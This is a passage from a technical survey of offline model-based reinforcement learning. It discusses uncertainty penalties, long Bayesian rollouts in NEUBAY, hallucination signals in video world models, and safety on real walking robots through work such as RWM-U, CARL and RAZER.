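Ni and colleagues come closest to replicating this result, using a different algorithm. Their Bayesian method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement passes a limit. When they lowered this limit from the highest disagreement in the dataset to the 90th percentile, rollouts became shorter and scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets. The average over the twelve D4RL robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. A stricter limit should reduce model error, so model exploitation is an unlikely cause of the drop. The critic's values were also far above the policies' actual returns, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

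When the model is accurate, the obvious remedy is to use longer rollouts. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) reports that long rollouts can give better Q-value estimates than model-free methods if the policy reacts to the simulated states. With a perfect simulator, there is no reason to stop rollouts after a few steps. The warning that existing methods will fail as models improve therefore applies only if researchers keep the rollouts short.

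Penalties appear to do more than prevent value explosions. If that were their only effect, they should stop helping once rollouts are long. With NEUBAY's long rollouts, a small penalty leaves the average D4RL score almost unchanged, but on the medium Hopper data, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. MOReL's model also overestimated returns on Hopper without a threshold. A critic's untrained values cannot explain this, because the comparison used total rewards.

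Model error becomes a problem again when rollouts are not truncated. Lin and colleagues (2026) present *ADM-V2*, a dynamics model built for rollouts that last the whole task, and report that other dynamics models get worse in this setting because their errors accumulate. According to Ni and colleagues, ADM-V2's long rollouts helped most when the uncertainty penalty was strong, while very long rollouts with a weak penalty could lower performance. The penalty therefore matters for long rollouts as well as truncated ones.

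Sims and colleagues acknowledge that dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. They treat model error as a separate problem and suggest adding a dynamics penalty to RAVL where that error is serious. It was serious on the DeepMind Control tasks where Barkley and Fridovich-Keil saw MBPO fail, so critics there learn from wrongly predicted steps as well as untrained values.

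Other evidence from outside D4RL does not clearly separate the two causes. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) finds persistent errors in the value estimates of agents trained offline in a learned model and attributes them to a mismatch between imagined and real rollouts, but untrained values at the end of a rollout could cause the same errors.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a MOPO-style penalty to a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model and visited more uncertain states. This may be model exploitation, but a policy trained only to maximise that reward should earn more of it anyway. Sims and colleagues kept a dynamics penalty in RAVL for image-based tasks because it improved performance.

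## Bayesian agents that adapt instead of avoiding the unknown

RAVL's pessimistic critics still steer the agent away from actions of uncertain value, some of which may be good even though the earlier policies never tried them. Bayesian methods leave these actions available by putting a probability distribution over the models that fit the data and training a policy to maximize average return across it. If the policy can also react to what happens after deployment, it can try an uncertain action and stop using it if the results are bad.

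Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, give the example of learning to drive across a city from a log that covers the big roads well but barely covers the side streets. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes, and a side street takes 10 if it is clear and 60 if it is jammed. If both are equally likely, committing to the side street takes 35 minutes on average, so a fixed policy should use the main road. An adaptive policy can enter the side street, see after two minutes whether it is jammed, and turn back if so. The trip then takes 10 or 24 minutes, or 17 on average.

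In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should preserve a policy's ability to improve when it will keep improving after deployment. The policy then needs a memory of recent events, some probability of trying actions missing from the log, and a way to correct its mistakes. HiP3 adapts by continuing to train its policies online, whereas a policy with memory can adapt with fixed weights because its input includes past observations.

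### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that learning from a limited set of training conditions turns even a fully observable environment into a POMDP, which they called the epistemic POMDP. The 2022 paper applies this idea to offline learning.

The agent starts with a prior P(M) over possible MDPs. After the log D, its posterior is P(M|D) ∝ P(M) · P(D|M), and the Bayesian objective is the average return

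J_Bayes(π) = E[J(π, M)], with M drawn from P(M|D).

This is also the average return in an imaginary game. Each episode starts with a random draw of one MDP from the posterior, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees the state s but not which MDP it is in. There is only one real environment, and the random draw represents the agent's uncertainty about it.

When the MDP is known, the best policy needs only the current state. In the epistemic POMDP, earlier steps contain evidence about the hidden M. After a step (s, a, r, s′), the agent's belief b(M) changes to

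b′(M) ∝ P_M(r, s′|s, a) · b(M),

so models that gave the observed outcome a high probability gain weight. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy loses nothing if it receives the current state and this belief instead of the whole history. A policy that receives the state alone can do far worse.

Their second example shows why. A room has four doors, one of them unlocked, and an image tells the agent which one. The log contains too few images for the agent to learn to read them reliably. Suppose the agent gives one door a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. A fixed policy that picks the most likely door gets out 70% of the time. Otherwise it pushes the same locked door forever, because the state has not changed. Extra pessimism would not help. Choosing at random does better. With the best fixed probabilities, which are proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.1, the agent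 needs 3.2 attempts on average. An agent that remembers which doors it has tried needs 1.6.

### An arm missing from the data

In the paper that introduced NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues compare the two approaches on a bandit with two arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The log contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and none of arm 1. The predictions of the reward networks they trained on this log differed only slightly for arm 0 and roughly ten times as much for arm 1.

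A penalised agent values each arm at its predicted reward minus λ times the disagreement. If λ is large enough, the agent always picks arm 0, as would an agent that compares lower confidence bounds. Its total reward over an episode of 100 pulls is then about 50, regardless of the reward from arm 1.

The Bayesian agent has no penalty. It trains on many versions of arm 1, some better than arm 0 and some worse, so it learns to test the arm before committing. A simple rule is to pull arm 1 ten times, stay with it if it gave a reward at least six times, and otherwise go back to arm 0. The table gives this rule's expected total reward over 100 pulls for the five versions of arm 1 that Ni and colleagues used as tests.

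| Probability that arm 1 pays | Always arm 0 | Test arm 1, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely for arm 1, the rule averages 60.2, close to the 62.5 of an agent that knows in advance which arm is better. Like the rule, the trained agent earned slightly less than the penalised agent when arm 1 was worse and much more when arm 1 was clearly better.

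Testing arm 1 is only worthwhile if the episode leaves the agent enough pulls to use what it learns. The result also depends on the prior. The log has no data on arm 1, so the spread of the networks' predictions there comes from their random starting weights and the way they extrapolate. If doctors never prescribed a drug because they knew it was harmful, a sensible prior would place it far below the recorded treatments, but that knowledge is not in the log used to train the ensemble.

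Ni and colleagues also prove that the Bayes-optimal policy can beat the best worst-case policy. CPPO's coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, among candidate models, of the error where the policy goes to the error on the data. Their proof instead averages each error over the posterior before taking the ratio. Suppose 90% of the posterior is on a model whose squared error is 0.01 on the data and 0.02 where the policy goes, and 10% is on a model with errors of 0.0001 and 0.5. The largest ratio is 5,000, but the ratio of the averages is about 7.5. The theorem shows only that favourable cases exist, and it assumes that the posterior gives some weight to the true dynamics.

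### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", extends this approach to simulated robots. It trains 128 probabilistic networks on the log, keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out steps, and treats them as equally likely environments. To generate a rollout, it

1. draws a logged state together with everything that came before it in that attempt,
2. picks one ensemble member and keeps it for the whole rollout,
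3. lets the policy choose actions from the full history, both real and imagined, and
4. stops when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest value found anywhere in the log, or when the task ends.

NEUBAY keeps one ensemble member for the whole rollout, as in the TS∞ scheme from PETS. If the member changed at every step, as in MBPO, the policy would have no single hidden environment to identify. NEUBAY's stopping rule resembles MACURA's, but MACURA also caps rollouts at ten steps, while NEUBAY lets them run up to the task's time limit.

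The actor and critic are recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from each step to the next. This summary replaces the belief b, although training does not force it to follow the Bayesian formula. A tiny change in the recurrent weights can greatly change the summary of a long history, so NEUBAY trains those weights with a much lower learning rate than the rest of the agent.

Long rollouts also need a model whose errors don't explode. NEUBAY's networks predict the change in the state and use layer normalisation, which rescales the k features in a hidden layer to a fixed overall size of √k. If W holds the output layer's weights, the mean prediction can move the state by at most √k‖W‖ per step and H√k‖W‖ over H steps. This bound grows linearly with the horizon, but it limits only how far the predicted state can move, so predictions within it can still be wrong.

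Layer normalisation had a large effect in practice. Ni and colleagues replayed recorded actions in their models across 18 combinations of training and test data. The 95th-percentile error exploded in 16 combinations without layer normalisation and the median error in 12, but neither exploded in any combination with it.

### Why longer rollouts reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another protection against inflated values. Follow one rollout for H steps from the history h_t. Each Bellman update sets a value to the predicted reward plus γ times the next value. Substituting each update into the one before it gives

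Q(h_t, a_t) ← r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q(h_{t+H}, a_{t+H}),

where r̂₁ to r̂_H are the model's predicted rewards. Only the last term relies on a value that this rollout has not trained, which is where edge-of-reach states cause trouble. Any error in it shrinks by a factor of γ^H before it reaches the start.

Errors in the predicted rewards have the opposite effect, because a longer rollout includes more of them. Suppose γ = 0.99, the critic overestimates the final value by 100, and every predicted reward is 0.1 too high.

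| Horizon H | Overestimation from the critic | Overestimation from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 52.6 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 512 | 0.6 | 9.9 |

One more step lowers the total error as long as the step's reward error is below (1 − γ) times the critic's error, which is 1 in this example. Once the rollout drifts far enough for its reward error to exceed this threshold, further steps make the estimate worse. NEUBAY uses disagreement to estimate where this happens.

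An ablation with fixed horizons supports the argument. Average scores on the twelve D4RL robot datasets were 14.8 with 3-step rollouts, 24.8 with 10 steps, 70.6 with 256 steps and 80.1 with the adaptive rule. In 21 of the 23 tasks that last 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps, far longer than most offline methods use.

### Results on 33 datasets

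Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY with six runs on each of 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL. The table compares its average scores with those of the best pessimistic model-based method on each benchmark. On Adroit, that method is MoMo, which measures uncertainty with an energy-based model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
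| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY had the best published average on seven datasets. Four of those leads are smaller than two points, and only three are statistically significant. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment.

How NEUBAY compares with pessimistic methods depends on the dataset. It was statistically tied with the best method, or ahead of it, on five of 11 datasets from poor policies, five of seven with mediocre behaviour but fairly broad coverage, and only three of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. On one of the narrow datasets, a few thousand steps of people twirling a pen with the Adroit hand, NEUBAY scored 20.8 and behaviour cloning scored 71.0. With so little data, the policy should probably stay close to the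 recorded behaviour.

Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The heaviest penalty lowered the D4RL robot average from 80.1 to 57.4. A smaller one raised the score on the random Hopper data from 24.5 to 48.2, and another raised the pen score to 35.9, but each improvement needed a different penalty weight λ. Removing the penalty therefore avoids a difficult tuning problem but lowers scores on some datasets.

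NEUBAY's scores on the D4RL robots and NeoRL are weaker evidence for adaptation than they first appear. When Ni and colleagues removed the agent's memory, its average fell only to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and rose slightly, to 66.8, on NeoRL. The D4RL drop came entirely from the medium-replay Hopper data, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2. Over the other eleven datasets, the agent without memory was a point ahead. Most of these tasks apparently don't require the agent to work out which environment it is in, so its scores there mainly reflect its long rollouts. Memory mattered much more in AntMaze, where removing it cut the average on the two smaller mazes (four of the six datasets) from 43.2 to 1.3.

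NEUBAY also retains some pessimism, because it trains ten critics and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in its targets. Ni and colleagues regard this as a way to stabilise training, since online methods use it too. Replacing this setup with standard SAC lowered the D4RL robot average to 70.3.

### Earlier methods that kept a penalty

Most earlier Bayesian methods were more pessimistic than this. Ghosh and colleagues think an accurate posterior over dynamics can't be obtained in most applications, so their algorithm, APE-V, uses an ensemble of value functions instead. According to Ni and colleagues, APE-V trains the ensemble with pessimistic targets that take the minimum over several critics.

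MAPLE, from 2021, trains a recurrent policy on an ensemble of dynamics models, as NEUBAY does, but penalises uncertainty and stops rollouts after at most 20 steps. MoDAP, from 2024, has no penalty but also keeps rollouts short. It keeps adjusting its models while the policy trains so that they stay different from one another, which changes the set of possible environments as the agent learns. On the D4RL robots, MAPLE averages 61.3 and MoDAP 74.5. CBOP, which values actions at a lower bound, averages 79.3, less than a point below NEUBAY, so pessimistic Bayesian methods can score highly too.

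*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plans by searching through possible futures, and updates its belief at each step to favour the ensemble members that predict that step best. It still subtracts a MOBILE-style penalty for disagreement about value, because all the members were trained on the same data and there may be regions where none of them generalises well.

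*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) samples N models but also uses a pessimistic subset of k of them. It proves that, for a fixed k, the average value estimate never rises as N grows. Sampling more models makes this agent more cautious, whereas NEUBAY uses a larger ensemble to represent the posterior more accurately.

### Mistakes that adaptation cannot repair

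A belief update only moves weight between models the agent already considers possible. If all 100 of NEUBAY's networks make the same mistake, no experience after deployment will lead the agent to the right model. AntMaze may be an example, since all of Park and Lee's learned models let the robot walk through some walls. An agent that trains only in such models never practises what to do when those walls stop it. In NEUBAY's failed AntMaze runs, the robot often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls, although Ni and colleagues mainly blame sparse rewards and the difficulty of modelling contact.

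A large ensemble helps but does not solve this problem. The D4RL robot average fell to 71.6 with 20 members instead of 100, and to 65.9 with five. Ni and colleagues think more than 100 members would add little on these tasks.

Exploration after deployment can also do lasting harm. In the earlier example with three plausible models, long strides scored 75, 70 or 60, and leaning far forward scored 95, 95 or 20. Suppose the robot can feel itself tipping and return to long strides, losing five points. Trying to lean then scores 95, 95 or 55, an average of about 82, compared with 68 for long strides. But if the first fall breaks the robot, it can't use what it learned, and the third outcome stays at 20. Leaning still averages 70, so a Bayesian agent would accept a one-in-three chance of breaking unless the reward fully counted the damage.

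Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty for safety-critical uses. They add in their position paper that an adaptive policy can also be risk-averse, revising its decisions with new evidence while still avoiding dangerous ones. NEUBAY's experiments with a penalty do not test this because they measured scores, not accidents.

NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout. Disagreement can be less accurate here than in a penalty, because it only has to exceed the threshold for the worst errors. In 5 of the 18 combinations, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was below 0.6, which would matter more for a method that penalises every step. But when all the ensemble members share an error, the rollout can continue for hundreds of steps, collecting unpenalised rewards from states the real robot would never reach. The threshold is also the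 highest disagreement in the log, so a single unusual step can raise it for every rollout.

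## Image-based world models, real robots and safety

Most of the evidence on offline model-based methods comes from simulated robots whose exact joint angles and speeds the agent can read. A real robot has noisy sensors and often a camera. Working from images changes how the agent can measure uncertainty, and because a real robot can break, it also matters what a penalty on uncertainty protects it from.

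### Measuring uncertainty in a latent space

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to control. Image-based methods therefore train a network, called an encoder, to compress each image into a shorter code called the latent state z. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and the action, and a decoder can turn the prediction back into an image. Researchers usually call the whole system a world model.

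Ensemble disagreement can be measured on predicted latent states as well as on physical quantities such as joint angles. LOMPO, an offline method from 2020, penalises log-likelihood variance, which hardly tracked model error in Lu and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah. LOMPO's own tests included closing a drawer with a real robot arm. V-D4RL, a later image-based counterpart to D4RL, includes an offline version of the world-model agent DreamerV2 that instead penalises disagreement between mean predictions. *DoublyAware*, an extension of the latent planning method TD-MPC for humanoid robots, separates uncertainty into a planning part and a policy part.

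The scale of a latent space is arbitrary, so a penalty weight λ that suits one trained encoder may be far too strong or too weak for another.

The encoder can also discard a difference that matters. If it gives wet asphalt and ice the same code, every ensemble member receives the same input for both, so any uncertainty estimate u(z,a) is the same for both, however many members the ensemble has. Feature collapse can cause a similar problem in networks that read exact states, but there each member learns its own features, so some may still preserve the difference.

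### Hallucination in video models

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of such errors. It defines hallucination as output that is fluent and visually plausible but does not match reality. It distinguishes three types and proposes a warning signal for each, without using an ensemble.

| Type | What goes wrong | Signal |
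|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current image | Round-trip residual, u_r |
| Action-marginalised | The prediction hardly depends on the action | Flow instability, u_f |
| Scene-diverging | A rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball teleporting back into play | Inter-seed variance, u_s |

The round-trip residual decodes a predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes the image again and measures the change:

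u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

The other two signals depend on how the model generates a prediction. It starts from random noise and refines it in several small steps, producing a guess of the final result at each step. Flow instability measures how much this guess still changes in the second half of the steps. Inter-seed variance measures how much the results differ when the model repeats the process from different random noise. Fast motion in a scene raises all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the average change in the latent state per step.

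A world model with 350 million parameters, based on Dreamer 4, was trained on 200 simulated control tasks. The full dataset, MMBench2, contains 65,600 attempts at 210 tasks, or 427 hours of video, and comes with the simulators. The other ten tasks were kept out of the initial training.

To measure how good a rollout was, Hansen and Wang compared its images with the real ones using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), on which 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error. They subtracted the PSNR of a trivial prediction that repeats the last real frame. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation with this measure of about 0.80 in size. (The correlation is negative because a high signal goes with a poor rollout.)

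This correlation is about as strong as the best rank correlations between ensemble disagreement and error on D4RL, and the method needs only one model. But the test pooled sequences from all 200 tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between easy and hard tasks. An agent needs to know when the model is unreliable within its own task. The test also used recorded sequences, whereas exploitation occurs in the rollouts of a policy optimised against the model.

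Hansen and Wang interpret inter-seed variance as epistemic uncertainty, but all the samples come from one network. If a ball can bounce either left or right, the samples should differ no matter how much data the network was trained on. The samples will also be similar when the network assigns high probability to a wrong outcome. As with MOPO's penalty, inter-seed variance may work in these tests because the simulated tasks contain little randomness.

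The round-trip residual, u_r, has a different weakness, which is that it may be low when the model reconstructs an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. In one of Hansen and Wang's examples, the model reconstructs an unseen maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. Because the wrong maze is a familiar image, it may pass through the decoder and encoder almost unchanged. On average, though, the residual did respond to unfamiliar tasks. On the ten new tasks, it fell from 3.86 before any training on them to 0.98 after training on all the data collected there.

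### Whether more data prevents hallucination

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from poor data coverage. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the training data, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. They then continued training with every task sampled equally often, which raised the second group's share about 14-fold. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels, which is roughly an 18% reduction in squared error, and all three signals fell.

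They also collected 50 attempts at each new task in several ways and trained the model further on each set. In the "curiosity" version, the agent imagined several courses of action and carried out the one with the highest u_r. The table gives rollout quality relative to repeating the last frame, and the score, from 0 to 1, of a planner that used the model. Random actions scored 0.118.

| Data from the new tasks | Rollout quality (decibels) | Task score |
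|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Curiosity produced results close to those from experts and humans, which supports the claim that its signal finds gaps worth filling. However, image quality did not reliably predict control performance. Without new data, the model's squared error was about 18 times that of a frozen frame. Training on random actions made the images far more accurate, but the planner did worse. The scores average only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. Hansen and Wang suggest that planning mostly tests the model in the narrow region that leads to the goal. A measure of hallucination that counts every pixel equally can therefore miss the errors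 that matter to a policy.

Curiosity is also the opposite of pessimism, because the agent deliberately goes where its model is least reliable. This is a low-risk way to learn in a simulator, but it could lead a physical robot to choose the action most likely to make it fall. A purely offline learner cannot collect this data at all. Hansen and Wang did not use their signals to penalise a policy, and they leave open whether their findings apply to larger models or real robots.

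### A penalised policy on two walking robots

RWM-U provides direct evidence about penalties on real robots. This is the model in which Singh found that disagreement ranked errors well but greatly understated their size. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used it to train walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and Unitree G1, a humanoid, in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*.

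RWM-U takes measured speeds, joint positions and torques as input, not images. A recurrent network reads the last 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, and five output heads each predict the next observation. The uncertainty u is the variance of their five mean predictions. The policy trains on the penalised reward r − λu, as in MOPO, but with PPO instead of SAC. Li and colleagues call this combination MOPO-PPO, and chose PPO because it has proved more dependable for legged robots.

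Each round of training simulates 4,096 robots for 100 steps. Over 2,500 rounds, that is about a billion imagined steps, or 237 days of walking, which gives PPO many opportunities to find a rare error in the model. The effect of λ on the physical robots is consistent with this concern.

| Penalty weight λ | Behaviour on hardware |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unstable gaits and frequent collisions, despite high imagined rewards |
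| 1.0 | Stable walking |
| 2.0 | Standing still, or small movements that achieve little |

According to ETH Zurich's project page, the failures with a weak penalty included a complete breakdown of walking. In simulation, an unpenalised version, MBPO-PPO, also fell and collided on the walking tasks. It did less badly at reaching a target with a robot arm, provided the data covered the task well. MBPO-PPO also lacked an ensemble, so the tests that vary only λ are better evidence that the penalty matters.

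The useful range of λ is narrow, since 0.5 was too small in the evaluations and 2.0 was too large. The failures appeared only when the policies ran outside the learned model, so someone choosing λ from such runs would have to accept some falls. Li and colleagues do not report how many hardware trials they ran or how often the robots fell.

### Real data without failures

Li and colleagues next varied the share of real data in the ANYmal D dataset. The simulated data came from many stages of training a walking policy, and the real data came from running such a policy inside a safety boundary. They report normalized performance on the real robot.

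| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. The best offline policy scored higher than both, but its lead over the simulator-trained policy is about the size of the reported spread.

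More real data then made the policy worse and increased its failure rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of risky behaviour in the real recordings. The real data also lacked the contact labels available in simulation, which made the model's reward predictions less reliable. The amount of real data is also unclear, because the appendix describes about one hour of recordings, or 200,000 steps, so the larger amounts may contain repeated steps.

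Whichever explanation is right, the uncertainty penalty did not make up for the missing data. A model trained on few stumbles should be uncertain about them, and the penalty should steer the policy away from them, but the policy failed more often. Expert datasets in D4RL have the same weakness, which is harder to fix on a real robot because the missing data consist of accidents.

Li and colleagues describe their work as the first successful deployment of offline model-based learning on physical hardware, but LOMPO's drawer experiment came earlier. The introduction to Li and colleagues' paper makes a narrower claim, about full-scale tasks with an uncertainty penalty, which is easier to defend. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists the paper as an ICLR workshop publication.

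### What a bound on average return leaves open

"Safe" can mean at least three things for such a robot:

- **A lower bound on average return.** The policy should earn at least a certain amount on average.
- **A limit on the chance of catastrophe.** The probability of reaching a dangerous state during an attempt should be at most some small δ.
- **An alarm during deployment.** Something should signal when the robot enters a situation that its training did not cover.

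A training penalty provides at most the bound on average return, and only if the penalty really is as large as the model's error requires. That bound says surprisingly little about catastrophes. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it walks and nothing after it falls, with γ = 0.99. If it falls at step 500 on every attempt, its return is

100 × (1 − 0.99^500) ≈ 99.3.

Even an exact guarantee of 99 out of 100 would therefore allow a robot that always falls. A large penalty for falling would help, but a policy that maximises average return could still risk falls to move faster. If a fall subtracts 1,000 from the return and a faster gait adds 20 per attempt, the policy accepts up to a 2% chance of falling.

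Testing for rare catastrophes also takes many attempts. To conclude with 95% confidence that a robot falls on fewer than 1% of attempts, one would need about 300 independent attempts without a fall.

### CARL: learning what can go wrong elsewhere

An agent can collect data about accidents in environments where they are harmless. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) trains a PETS agent in many simulated environments that differ in some hidden property, such as the width of a car. The agent, CARL, then plans cautiously in a new environment, where accidents matter, and continues to update its model there.

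The reward-based rule, one of CARL's two rules for caution, scores a plan by the average of its worst predicted outcomes. The experiments used the worst half. Suppose eight of ten particles predict a reward of 100 for a sharp turn and two predict 0, while all ten predict 70 for a wide turn. The sharp turn has the higher average, 80, but the worst half of its outcomes averages 60, so CARL takes the wide turn.

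The other rule uses labels that mark some training states as catastrophic. Each ensemble member also learns to predict the probability of a catastrophe, and CARL scores a plan A by

R(A) − λg(A),

where R(A) is the average predicted reward. To calculate g(A), CARL takes the share of members at each step that predict a catastrophe with more than a threshold probability, and adds up these shares over the plan. If one member in five predicts a crash on each of three steps, g(A) is 0.6. This penalty targets danger itself, not unfamiliarity, but it does not limit the chance of a crash. A high enough reward can still outweigh it.

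Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the driving task, the methods trained on cars between 0.05 and 0.1 wide and were then tested on a car 0.2 wide. The other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. The version of CARL with the catastrophe rule hit it much less often and was the only method to complete the turn. In a task where a robotic hand rotates two balls, this version dropped them less often than ordinary fine-tuning at all six ball sizes.

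In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the methods were trained with pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all of them failed in nearly every episode. At the longest length, 2.5, CARL failed about as often as the others but kept the pole up for longer. The reward-based rule was also unreliable. On a HalfCheetah with a disabled front foot, it scored about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for fine-tuning without caution and about 1,400 for the catastrophe rule.

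Zhang and colleagues describe the ensemble's uncertainty about the hidden property as epistemic. However, each network trains on data from all the cars without being given their widths, so it models differences between cars as noise. With unlimited data, the networks would all predict the same wide distribution. CARL's sampled outcomes would still vary, which is enough for cautious planning, but a penalty on disagreement between the networks would not capture this variation.

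### RAZER: limits on predicted violations

*Mind the Uncertainty* introduced RAZER, an online planner that treats the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, charge a plan for aleatoric uncertainty, because more data will not make a gusty bridge safer, and reward it for epistemic uncertainty, because visiting an unfamiliar place improves the model. For a plan of H steps, the planner minimises

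task cost + w_A Σ √V_A − w_E Σ √V_E + w_S Σ [p > δ].

V_A is the members' average predicted variance, and V_E is their disagreement. The last term adds a fixed penalty w_S for every step on which the predicted probability p of breaking a safety constraint exceeds δ.

RAZER calculates p by fitting a Gaussian to the particles at each step. If a robot's predicted height averages 0.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the ceiling is at 0.8, the probability of hitting it is 2.3%. RAZER penalises the plan if δ is 1% but not if δ is 5%.

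The limit applies to each step separately. Over 30 steps with a probability just under 1% each, the total chance of a violation can reach 26% if the steps are independent. The calculation also needs uncertainty on the right scale. If the true standard deviation were 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.1, a predicted 2.3% probability would really be 16%. If the predicted standard deviation were 17 times too small, as Singh's measurements implied for RWM-U's disagreement, the real probability would be about 45%.

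In BridgeMaze, a simulated agent has to cross one of three bridges over lava, and strong winds sometimes hit the shortest. With the same learned model, PETS succeeded in 58% of 50 runs and RAZER in up to 96%. In PETS, the risk of a fall affects planning only if at least one of the sampled particles falls. With 20 particles, the sample would miss a fall with a probability of 5% about 36% of the time. RAZER bases its penalty directly on the predicted variance, but when the penalty was too large, the agent moved so slowly that its reward dropped.

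RAZER also broke a height limit on a noisy HalfCheetah far less often than PETS. In a third test, a four-legged robot leaned over a fragile object and almost always avoided it, but tracked its target less accurately. In a fourth, a robot arm dropped a box in fewer than 20% of attempts under considerable noise. The last two tests used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so they show that the planner can handle known randomness, but not how it performs when the model is wrong.

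An offline version of RAZER would have to reverse the sign of the epistemic term. It would then penalise both kinds of uncertainty, but could still weight them differently.

### An icy floor

Suppose ANYmal D learns to walk from a log recorded entirely on dry floors, with a well-chosen λ, and later steps onto ice. Its policy receives the robot's speeds, tilt, joint positions and joint speeds, along with its last actions and the commanded velocity. None of these inputs describes the floor or measures uncertainty. The penalty affected the policy during training, but the policy does not calculate u when it runs.

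Just before the first slip, the readings are the same as on a dry floor, so the policy takes the same step as it would there. The penalty did not discourage that step, because the log contains thousands like it.

Running the ensemble on the robot would not help at this moment. All five heads were trained on data from dry floors, so they all predict that the foot will grip, and u stays low. Disagreement measures how unfamiliar the inputs are, and these inputs are familiar even though the floor has changed. Once the robot slides, its tilt and speed may become unusual enough to raise u, but by then it may be too late to recover.

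Comparing predictions with what happens gives an earlier warning. If the model predicts no sideways movement, with a typical error of 0.02 metres per second, and the body moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second, the error is 15 times its usual size. A robot taking 50 readings per second could detect this within 0.02 seconds.

If ordinary errors were Gaussian and independent, such an alarm would go off by chance about every seven seconds with a threshold of three standard deviations, and about once in ten hours with a threshold of five. Real errors have heavier tails, so the threshold should come from recorded errors, not from the model's predicted variance. However, a high threshold delays the warning if the robot slips gradually.

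CARL might handle the ice better if its training had included floors with different amounts of friction. Some of its sampled outcomes would then involve slipping, and it could plan shorter steps from the start. An adaptive Bayesian policy might respond to the first slip, but only if some of its models allow for low friction. An ensemble trained only on the dry-floor log can't support either behavior unless its members happen to extrapolate usefully.

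A camera could show the ice before the robot reaches it. But the encoder may represent the ice as the most similar familiar surface, which is a perceptual hallucination, and the dynamics model would then predict a firm grip. The robot could check for this error by comparing the real image with its reconstruction. A large difference would be a reason to slow down, although clear ice on a familiar floor might change only a few pixels.

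### Safety filters

An alarm is useful only if something responds to it. A safety filter runs alongside the policy and checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. One simple rule allows action a in latent state z if

p_fail(z,a) ≤ δ and u(z,a) ≤ κ,

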